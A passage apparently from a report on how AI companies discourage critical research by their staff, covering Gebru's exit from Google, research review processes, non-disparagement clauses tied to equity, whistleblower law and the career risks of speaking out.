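The two sides also disagree about how Gebru's job ended. She had told her managers that she would leave, on a date to be agreed, unless they met several conditions. One was to identify everyone they had consulted about the paper and give her the exact feedback. Dean wrote that Google accepted her resignation. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, told her that her employment would end sooner than she had proposed. As Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* reports, Kacholia's reason was an email Gebru had sent to colleagues, which she considered inconsistent with what Google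 expected of a manager. In it Gebru had criticised the order to retract and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because these made no difference. "I hadn't resigned," Gebru wrote on Twitter, according to Fabiani (2020), in *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?*

By these accounts, Gebru made a conditional offer to leave later, and Google made her leave immediately. Colleagues could draw the same warning from this whether they called it a resignation or a firing. Dean later said he was sorry for how he had handled her exit, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

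Neither side denies that Google ordered the paper retracted, and that order was suppression even if the reviewers' criticisms were sound. The paper still appeared in the proceedings of a 2021 conference, with one author under a pseudonym, according to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*.

The effect on researchers who stayed is less clear. Bender asked MIT Technology Review not to name her Google co-authors because she feared repercussions for them, and she worried about "a chilling effect" on AI ethics research. Yet Fortune (2020) reported that a group of Google's AI researchers told management they had lost trust in Kacholia and no longer wanted to report to her. Jurowetzki and colleagues note that 2,695 Google employees had signed a letter supporting Gebru by February 2021. But signing a letter with thousands of others is safer than being the lead author of a critical paper, and some who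 signed may still have avoided writing such papers.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had tightened its review of research earlier that year. The article, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with current and former employees. Google declined to comment. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new procedure.

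Google already checked papers for problems such as trade secrets. Under the new procedure, researchers also had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing a sensitive topic. The topics included bias in Google's own services, systems that recommend content, the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, insurance and religion. Because researchers had to consult staff before starting, the procedure could make it harder to study these topics as well as to publish the results. In the decision model, the procedure raises *e*, the burden of approval, for the listed topics only.

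Google's list of topics was fairly clear, but the reason it gave for the list was not. On one internal page, Google warned that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. A researcher who read this could not assume a project was safe just because it looked harmless.

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In one, a senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide the real challenges. A draft of their paper had mentioned Google-owned YouTube and raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version instead said such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. In the second case,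 a source said that researchers had softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a translation paper at the reviewers' request.

The third paper showed that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. After review, the authors removed a discussion of how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

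The translation paper is the simplest case. If the source is right, the reviewers asked for the change and got it, which is a minor form of suppression. In correspondence about the recommendation paper, the manager asked for a positive tone, and a researcher later told reviewers that the authors had removed every reference to Google products. If somebody had also asked for that removal, it too was suppression. If nobody had, the authors went further than the request to satisfy the reviewers, and so censored themselves during the review. It is unclear from Reuters' account which happened.

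Four Google researchers, including Mitchell, told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's harms. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, sent a long internal email objecting to lawyers' changes to a paper on language models and likened them to "Big Brother stepping in". These researchers objected, but others who read about the three altered papers could have learned how to write their next paper so that it didn't prompt a hundred emails.

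### OpenAI's economic research

In 2025 Wired, citing four sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish negative economic findings. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, gives data on the jobs AI might replace as an example. At least two employees reportedly left over the issue, including Tom Cunningham, an economist who had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT and who later joined METR. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described pressure on his team to act as an advocacy arm for the company.

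Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, according to Wired, but that because it was releasing AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. OpenAI told the magazine that it had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024.

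Kwon's argument reasonably describes what a company owes the public, but an economist might take it to mean that a study of lost jobs should wait until OpenAI has a remedy to announce. A study of time saved at work would need no remedy and could come out at once. This reading of the memo would delay negative findings in particular, even though Kwon had imposed no such rule.

The team's place in the company could also encourage caution. It had belonged to a group led by Miles Brundage, who cited limits on publishing among his reasons for leaving. When OpenAI disbanded that group in 2024, Chatterji took over the economists, according to Fortune (2024). Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. An economist might expect Lehane's staff to read her draft with the company's reputation in mind, though this does not show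 that Lehane changed any paper.

OpenAI still studies jobs. One of its labour economists gave a public talk in April 2026, *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*. Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* reports that the company's Economic Research Exchange supports outside studies of how AI affects workers and firms. Both support the company's claim about the scope of its research. But a company can study jobs more widely and still hold back findings it dislikes, as Wired's sources alleged OpenAI did.

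Chatterji told The Indian Express, in *‘India is poised to lead global AI adoption’*, that his job required him to "stick close to the data". That is a good answer to worries about hype, but accurate findings can still mislead if the company selects which ones to publish. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), hoped that AI companies were not hiring economists just to promote their views.

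The OpenAI case is less well documented than the Google one. Reuters could compare drafts of Google papers with the published versions, while Gizmodo's account of the Wired report does not identify a paper that OpenAI blocked. The four sources and Cunningham say that OpenAI suppressed research, which OpenAI disputes. If managers turned papers down, the claim is correct. If economists stopped proposing certain studies because they expected a refusal, they were changing their research in anticipation of review. From outside, both would look like a company reluctant to publish.

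### Legitimate reasons for review

Companies have good reasons to read papers before publication. A reviewer of the paper on leaked training data, for example, would need to check that it did not contain a stranger's phone number. Reviewers of safety research may find instructions that would help someone misuse a model, or details of how a company trains its systems. Dean told staff that Google wanted its review to be as rigorous as that of academic journals. Other employers also edit what their staff publish under the organisation's name.

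Legal review is harder to judge. A lawyer might fairly tell computer scientists that they aren't qualified to decide whether a leak breaks European privacy law. But the lawyer also has a reason to remove an accurate sentence if it could be used against the company in court. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which discusses outside inspections of AI companies, points out that evidence that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately may help establish negligence. A published paper could provide the same evidence. Researchers who understand this may keep such sentences out of their drafts, or avoid research that could produce the evidence.

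An allegation about Meta shows how this could affect which data researchers collect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes documents that four Meta staff members gave to Congress. The four said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, to avoid regulatory concerns. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the lawyers did give this advice, a researcher who received it would probably not propose another study of children, so Meta would not need to block one.

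Reviewers can apply even well-founded standards unevenly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who argue that the technology industry distorts research on its products, compare the statistical standards in several Meta studies. In research on the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The *p*-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least that large, was 0.015. It rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the researchers did not count the result as significant. In an earlier Meta study, researchers had accepted any *p*-value below 0.1 as evidence that the platform benefited people's well-being.

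The stricter standard may have been better science, since a study that tests many outcomes will find some effects by chance. A few studies chosen by critics can't show that anyone picked a standard to please reviewers. They do suggest testing for bias by checking whether a company's researchers demand more evidence for bad news than for good news of the same kind.

### What records would show

Reuters compared drafts with published papers, which can reveal changes made during review. Changes made in anticipation of review happen before submission, so an investigator would need dated versions from that period. If a researcher deleted "YouTube" after a reviewer's comment, the reviewer probably caused the change. If she deleted it a week before submitting and told a co-author that the lawyers would object anyway, she was anticipating review. Without that message, an investigator couldn't rule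 out a scientific reason for the deletion, such as having tested too few videos.

A drop in research proposals could reveal studies that never reached a draft. Suppose that in the year before a company introduces a sensitive-topics rule, its researchers propose 60 studies on the listed topics and 200 on others. The next year they propose 36 and 180. Proposals on other topics fell by 10 per cent, so without the rule we might have expected 54 proposals on the listed topics, 18 more than the researchers made. The rule may have discouraged those 18 studies. An investigator should count only researchers employed in both years, because otherwise the departure of people like Gebru and Mitchell could be mistaken for self-censorship among those who stayed. The investigator should also ask researchers why they changed topics, since some may have lost interest.

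Outsiders can rarely carry out such checks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on failed measures against hate speech, and could not tell whether the company had tried any measures that failed. Its experiment logs would show whether it had, and drafts or emails might show whether staff had wanted to publish the results.

The number of papers that reviewers block would be easier for a company to release, but it could be misleading. If reviewers block 5 of 100 papers one year and none of 90 the next, they may have become more lenient, or researchers may have learned what to leave out.

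## Equity and contracts that forbid criticism

A researcher who expects company reviewers to block a critical paper could resign and write it elsewhere, but she may lose shares if she leaves, and a contract may still forbid her from criticising the company. The public learned of such contracts at OpenAI in 2024 and at Google DeepMind in 2026, in both cases largely because people who had just left spoke about them.

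### How equity gives staff something to lose

Companies usually hand over equity in instalments. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. After 18 months, $1.5 million has vested and $2.5 million has not. If she publishes a critical blog post and the company fires her, she loses the $2.5 million, so that sum is part of *L*, the amount she would lose if penalised in the decision model. If she has to resign before she can publish, the loss is certain, as it was for Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his equity vested. The unvested part shrinks as she waits, but many companies make new grants every year, so she may never reach a date when all her equity has vested.

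A researcher who leaves an AI company loses the same unvested equity whether she is fired for criticizing it or quits to look after a sick parent. Unvested equity therefore deters criticism only to the extent that she thinks she would lose her job for it. Some respondents to Movchan's survey evidently thought they would lose theirs.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell when the company is private. Employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. The company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell, so a former employee who has annoyed it might keep her shares but be unable to sell them. Google employees can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer because Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded.

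A coming stock-market listing gives researchers more to lose by criticizing their employer. Suppose a private company plans to list in six months, and a researcher holds vested shares worth $2 million at the last price investors paid. If she expects the listing to double the price, she stands to receive $4 million but still depends on the company to let her collect it. Newly listed companies usually stop staff from selling for a further period, often about six months. Once that period ends, she can sell all her vested shares, and the company loses most of its hold over them. If worry about equity keeps people quiet, criticism should become more common soon afterward, although it might also rise because newly rich researchers can afford to lose their jobs. Until the period ends, a damaging paper could also lower the price her colleagues receive, so she may fear their anger as well as management's.

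### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

Companies often ask departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, but they normally pay for that promise with severance the employee would not otherwise receive. An employee can decline the severance and be no worse off. OpenAI's exit papers instead put at risk equity the employee had already earned.

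Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. The equity was worth about $2 million, roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could speak publicly about the agreement. Former colleagues who had signed could not even confirm that it existed, which helps to explain why outsiders did not hear of it sooner.

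Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X within a day or so of Piper's article. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He added that the provision should never have been in the papers, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published a second article based on company documents. One was a termination letter that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. Others, which set up the company that held the employees' equity, gave OpenAI broad powers over that equity and carried Altman's signature from April 2023. The signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read or remembered the provision. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations,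 except where these were mutual, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had also limited former employees to selling $2 million of shares in a tender offer, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then said that both groups would have the same limits. Under the earlier limits, a former employee with $10 million of vested equity would have needed several sales to cash it out, even after keeping all of it.

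The documents make the OpenAI case the best evidence that a frontier developer's contracts could deter criticism. They do not show how many people had criticisms to make, and some who signed may have left on good terms and given the clause little thought. Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is also compatible with a strong chilling effect, since the threat alone may have kept people from criticizing the company.

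OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement could have restricted research as well as interviews and blog posts. For example, a former employee might join a university and show, using only the public version of ChatGPT, that it gave dangerous medical advice. Her paper would reveal no secret, so a confidentiality agreement should not stop her from publishing it, but a promise never to disparage OpenAI might. She could ask the company for permission, but then she would be submitting her research to OpenAI for review again. No former employee has publicly identified a paper they abandoned for this reason.

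### Pricing the risk

Kokotajlo's figures can show how much even a small risk of losing equity might matter to somebody in his financial position. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that criticism will cost her the full $2 million. The expected cost, *pL* in the decision model, is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000. The 5 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has measured what OpenAI's staff believed.

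That figure treats each dollar as equally important, which is unrealistic for a family with most of its wealth in one company. Economists often assume instead that the value of wealth rises with its logarithm, so that each halving of wealth hurts equally. If $2 million is 85 per cent of her family's wealth, the total, *W*, is about $2.35 million, and losing the equity would leave about $353,000. To find the certain loss, *C*, that would be as bad as the 5 per cent risk, we set the two equal:

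ln(*W* − *C*) = 0.95 ln *W* + 0.05 ln(0.15*W*)

This gives *C* = *W*(1 − 0.15^0.05), or about $213,000. Speaking would have to matter as much to her as keeping that sum, which is more than twice the expected cost.

A colleague with the same $2 million of equity but $20 million in total wealth would be much less worried. By the same method, a 5 per cent risk of losing the equity is as bad for him as a certain loss of about $105,000. The contract therefore puts the most pressure on people with little wealth outside the company, possibly including many younger researchers.

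Reassurance from the company helps but may not remove the fear. If OpenAI's promise reduced the perceived risk from 5 to 1 per cent, the risk would still be as bad for the less wealthy researcher as losing about $44,000 for certain. She might accept that to warn the public about a serious danger but think it far too much for a paper on a minor flaw.

Kokotajlo faced something closer to a certain loss if he believed the exit papers. By refusing to sign, he showed that he valued his freedom to speak more than the equity. His choice is not good evidence of what a typical employee would have done, because people willing to give up 85 per cent of their wealth are presumably rare.

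### Anthropic's past agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, after a discussion on the online forum LessWrong about whether the company had asked former staff to sign them, its co-founder Sam McCandlish posted a statement there. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such a clause to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission.

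McCandlish said that anyone who had signed a clause forbidding criticism was free to say so, and promised that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. A former employee who had found a fault in the company's safety tests could rely on that promise, but one who wanted to criticise its treatment of staff or its choice of customers might not be sure that it applied.

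If McCandlish's description is accurate, someone who refused to sign gave up severance pay but kept her shares, so she had much less to lose than Kokotajlo did. Staff whose employment contracts contained the clause had already accepted it when they joined, probably before they had anything to criticise.

### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

The clause that caused trouble at Google DeepMind was also in agreements staff signed while employed there. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids. She came to oppose Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, and an April 2026 agreement that let the US military use Google's AI in classified work.

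*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori wrote to her team and asked to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that she helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026, and that she had first learned of Nimbus when Google fired American employees who protested against it in 2024. The dismissals led her to the cause, though they might have frightened other staff.

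She resigned in October, and the BBC published an interview with her the next day. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, she told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but "being sued by Google is different". A dismissed employee loses her pay and unvested shares, but a lawsuit could also use up her savings, and Alphabet could afford to continue one far longer than she could.

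On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month over Google's military work, posted the clause on X. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, a kind of document that a new employee might reasonably expect to cover only secrets. He wrote that the clause forbade any criticism forever, with no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law protects. Kirsch said he had already complained about the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

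The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity for fear of action from the company. Dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, which summarises the Post's report, quotes one of the employees as saying that staff speaking out was often the only way people learned about harms from AI. Dozens are a small part of DeepMind's workforce. Others may have agreed but preferred not to say so on their employer's platform, or they may not have cared.

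In response, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on disparagement would end when they left. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, as the employees interviewed by the Post wanted.

These steps leave some restrictions in place. New hires still may not disparage Google while they work there. Existing staff still have the old wording in their contracts, though an executive has assured them about what will happen when they leave. A court might hold Google to that assurance, but a former employee would have to be willing to litigate. Amending the contracts would remove that worry.

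Google gave its assurance nine days after Kirsch and Liguori went public, which suggests that publicity achieved what Kirsch's internal complaint had not. But the complaint may have started a review that was still under way. Google also did not say exactly when it changed the terms for new hires, so it may have done that before either of them spoke.

It is harder to tell whether the clause had kept people quiet. Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, quotes Kirsch's claim that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts prohibited public criticism. But IBTimes UK reports that Liguori's interview prompted current staff to check their contracts, and some then found the clause. Staff who had forgotten the clause or never noticed it cannot have stayed silent because of it. The interview may have created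 a fear among them that Google's assurance then reduced.

Staff may have had other reasons to be afraid, even without a lifelong clause forbidding criticism. Liguori's IBTimes UK article, *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*, describes people who were scared for their careers and felt watched. Google answered that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Those channels could help staff complain to managers, but they didn't give staff permission to publish their complaints.

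### What the law protects

Some of these contracts forbid more than a court would enforce. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.

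If a DeepMind researcher found that the company's tests had missed a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and managers released the model anyway, her information would tend to show a danger to health. The law would therefore allow her to report it to her employer, even though the clause Kirsch posted made no exception for such reports. Going to a newspaper would be riskier. She would normally have to show that she believed the information was substantially true, was not acting for personal gain and had good reason to go outside the company, for instance because she had already reported the problem internally. A tribunal would also have to find her choice reasonable in the circumstances.

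Liguori's criticism fits the Act less easily. She was mainly making a moral judgement about contracts the public already knew about, and the Act protects disclosures of information. The Act covers failures abroad, so she could argue that she had information tending to show a crime, but she would have to persuade a tribunal that her belief was reasonable. If she only wanted to say that an AI company should not work for armies, section 43J would probably not help her.

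An unenforceable clause can still frighten staff. One employee who spoke to the Post doubted that Google could enforce the ban and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The employee was guessing at Google's motive, and lawyers often copy broad clauses from older contracts without considering every possible use.

In the United States, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, forbids anyone from impeding people who want to report possible breaches of securities law to the agency. The rule expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and it applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

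The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

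The SEC rule would help the researcher with the failed weapons test if the company had told investors that its tests were reliable, because misleading investors may break securities law. If the company had said nothing to investors, she might have no securities violation to report, however dangerous the model was.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with AI risks more directly. It forbids frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, such a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal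 reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who ran a weapons test would probably qualify, but an economist at the same company who heard about it might not. SB 53 also does not cover a study showing that a hiring tool is unfair to older applicants, though another law might. California separately protects employees in general when they report breaches of the law to the authorities.

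The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would reach further. It would protect employees and contractors who tell a federal agency, Congress or a manager about a breach of federal law relating to AI, or about a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. No employment agreement could take this right away. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early November 2026.

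SB 53 and the SEC rule protect reports to people in authority, as the federal bill would, but none of the three would secure a researcher's right to publish a paper. If the attorney general receives a report of the failed weapons test in confidence, an investigator may act on it, but scientists at other companies cannot check the method or test their own models for the same fault. British law comes closer where it allows public disclosure, but a cautious researcher is unlikely to risk her savings on whether a tribunal will find her disclosure reasonable.

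### Whether equity also buys optimism

Equity might change what researchers believe as well as what they say. A researcher who will be rich if her company succeeds has a reason to hope that its critics are wrong, and she may come to believe it. She would then be saying what she believes rather than censoring herself, and she would be a poor judge of whether the money had affected her.

Experiments outside AI suggest that having a stake in an outcome can change how people read evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff or defendant. Pairs failed to agree 28 per cent of the time when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6 per cent when they learned them afterwards. Participants who already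 knew their side seem to have read the file in their own favour. A researcher who receives equity on joining is in a similar position when she first sees the company's internal safety results, although she has far more at stake and years to notice her mistakes.

People in finance have also backed their optimism with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong, in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), examined the personal home purchases of managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crash. Had the managers secretly expected house prices to fall, they should have sold their homes or put off buying, but they did neither, and many bought second homes during the boom. This suggests that they shared their industry's optimism about housing, though it does not show that their pay was the reason.

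Researchers' decisions to sell or keep shares would be a less useful test at an AI company. A researcher may sell to buy a house or diversify her savings. One who keeps all her shares may expect the company's models to become immensely powerful, which is a reason to expect profits and may also be why she is afraid. Kokotajlo had most of his family's wealth in OpenAI and still lost confidence in the company.

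A better test would compare people who received different amounts of equity by luck. Suppose a company hires 40 safety researchers in the month before a funding round triples its share price and 40 in the month after, and offers each researcher shares worth $1 million on the day they join. Those in the first group soon hold $3 million each, while those in the second still hold $1 million. If holding more equity makes researchers more optimistic, the first group should later be more confident, on average, that the company's models are safe, even when they trust that their answers are anonymous. If the two groups are equally confident in those anonymous answers but the first group criticises the company less in public, fear of losing the money would be the better explanation.

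## Career risk in a market with few employers

A researcher who has sold her shares and is free to criticise her company still has to find her next job. An accountant who falls out with one employer can work for almost any other business, but a researcher who studies the most capable AI models has fewer choices because much of her work needs unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggested that some academics joined companies for access to data and computing power.

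The number of employers a researcher can choose from depends on what she studies. A university or a nonprofit could employ her to test chatbots that anyone can use, but if she studies how a model's behaviour changes during training, she may have to work for one of the companies that train such models.

### How concentrated the jobs are

The broadest figures on AI hiring cover far more than frontier research. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022 in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. Of the people who left an AI job for another company in 2022, 73.0 per cent went to the 10 per cent of companies that received the most, up from 55.8 per cent in 2010. The share for other jobs stayed near 83 per cent, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained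 less so than hiring for other jobs.

A tenth of companies is also a lot of employers, since the American network alone had 2,255 companies in 2022. JPMorgan Chase and Walmart were among its ten most central. Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords in job titles and descriptions, which would pick up a bank's fraud-detection engineer as well as someone training a frontier model. They also found that in the United States, 72.6 per cent of the most central companies for AI workers kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent for other workers. A critic whom today's leading companies won't hire might therefore find different companies leading in a few years, although the data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

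Safety research is a much smaller market. About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety at 67 organisations, according to a rough 2025 count based mainly on organisations' websites, LinkedIn pages and published work. That is an average of nine each, so many probably have few openings in a given year. The count is probably too low for the large companies, where many staff work on safety part of the time.

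### When employers share an opinion

Confidentiality makes a company researcher more dependent on references. If she has published little for three years, another employer can't read her recent work and may ask her former manager about it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, call the AI industry "relatively tight-knit" and cite a description of San Francisco's AI researchers as a small circle who work together during the week and socialise at weekends. The description is one insider's impression, and there is little public evidence on how AI companies use references.

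Suppose a researcher has publicly criticised his employer, and five other companies do the kind of work he wants. Each has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting him because of the criticism. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject him is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. If they share one opinion of him, perhaps because they all call the same former manager, the chance is 30 per cent. The average number of rejections is 1.5 in both cases, but a shared opinion makes rejection by all five about 123 times as likely.

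If being shut out would cost him $3 million in future earnings, the expected cost of speaking (*pL* in the decision model) is about $7,300 when the companies decide independently and $900,000 when they share an opinion. Even a small chance of a shared opinion matters. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the five companies share one, and they otherwise decide independently, the chance that all five reject him is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.0024, or 3.2 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the case where they share an opinion.

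A sixth employer would reduce the researcher's risk of being shut out only if it judged him independently. If the first five share one opinion of him, there is a 30 per cent chance that all of them reject him. An independent sixth with the same chance of rejecting him would cut the risk of being shut out to 9 per cent, but if it called the same manager as the others, the risk would stay at 30 per cent.

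Visa rules can further reduce the number of possible employers. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B visa, a common visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change to another status or leave the country. If only two of the five companies could make an offer in time, the chance that both would reject the researcher would be 9 per cent, even if they decided independently.

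Non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival for a period after they leave, matter more in London than in San Francisco, because British courts will enforce reasonable ones while California law voids nearly all of them. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some departing staff in Britain to such clauses for up to a year, on full pay. Even with pay, a year is a long time to be away from frontier research. The clauses bind people who leave on good terms as well as critics, but they still make it harder to resign in order to speak out.

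### What happened to people who spoke

AIWI searched for whistleblowing cases in AI and large technology companies, found more than 70, and has published 22. Six of those involve named people and the rest involve anonymous sources. Of the six named people, three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, one kept his job and one could not find work. The summary gives no outcome for the sixth.

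Several of the six were not AI researchers. Shane Jones was a software engineer at Microsoft who complained to regulators that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. He still works there, according to AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories*. Lukasz Krupski, who is out of work, prepared cars for customers at a Tesla service centre in Norway. Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, was a product manager. The others were Timnit Gebru, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who resigned in 2018 over a censored search engine for China.

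AIWI chose cases with a substantial public record, which would leave out anyone who complained, lost a job and got no press coverage. Fame may also have helped the founders, since donors are more likely to back people they have heard of. AIWI used public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side. It concludes that outcomes are "not universally negative", which is true of these six people, but a researcher can infer little from that about her own chances.

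The careers of the anonymous sources are unknown. Some were not company staff. One source for a story about xAI's contract with the Pentagon, for example, was a former Pentagon official. AIWI points out that these sixteen cases from one year outnumber the named cases from nearly a decade. But it selected both groups itself, so the comparison can't show that insiders have become more afraid to give their names.

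Beri and Baker studied a larger group, drawing 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases covered 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. These figures are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear. This sample is also biased towards famous cases, and it includes only people whose reports succeeded. People whose reports failed may have fared worse.

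### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for alleged leaking (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). The report relied on one person with knowledge of the matter, and it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

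Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI could not stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders and, after a security incident, to members of the board. Human resources gave him a formal warning. Several months later OpenAI fired him over a different document, about safety preparations, which he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that staff often shared documents like this. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

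In The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a republished New York Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". The dismissal papers might show whether that is true, but neither side appears to have published them. Without them, a colleague can't tell whether it is safe to take a security complaint to the board.

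The company may have had other motives for dismissing Aschenbrenner. He was one of the few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Sam Altman's return after the board removed Altman in 2023. He said that before his dismissal a lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

Both men continued their careers. Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays on AI and started an investment fund, and Izmailov later worked at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner now has far more influence than he had at OpenAI, but he no longer works as a safety researcher there or at a rival.

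### Tracing leaks

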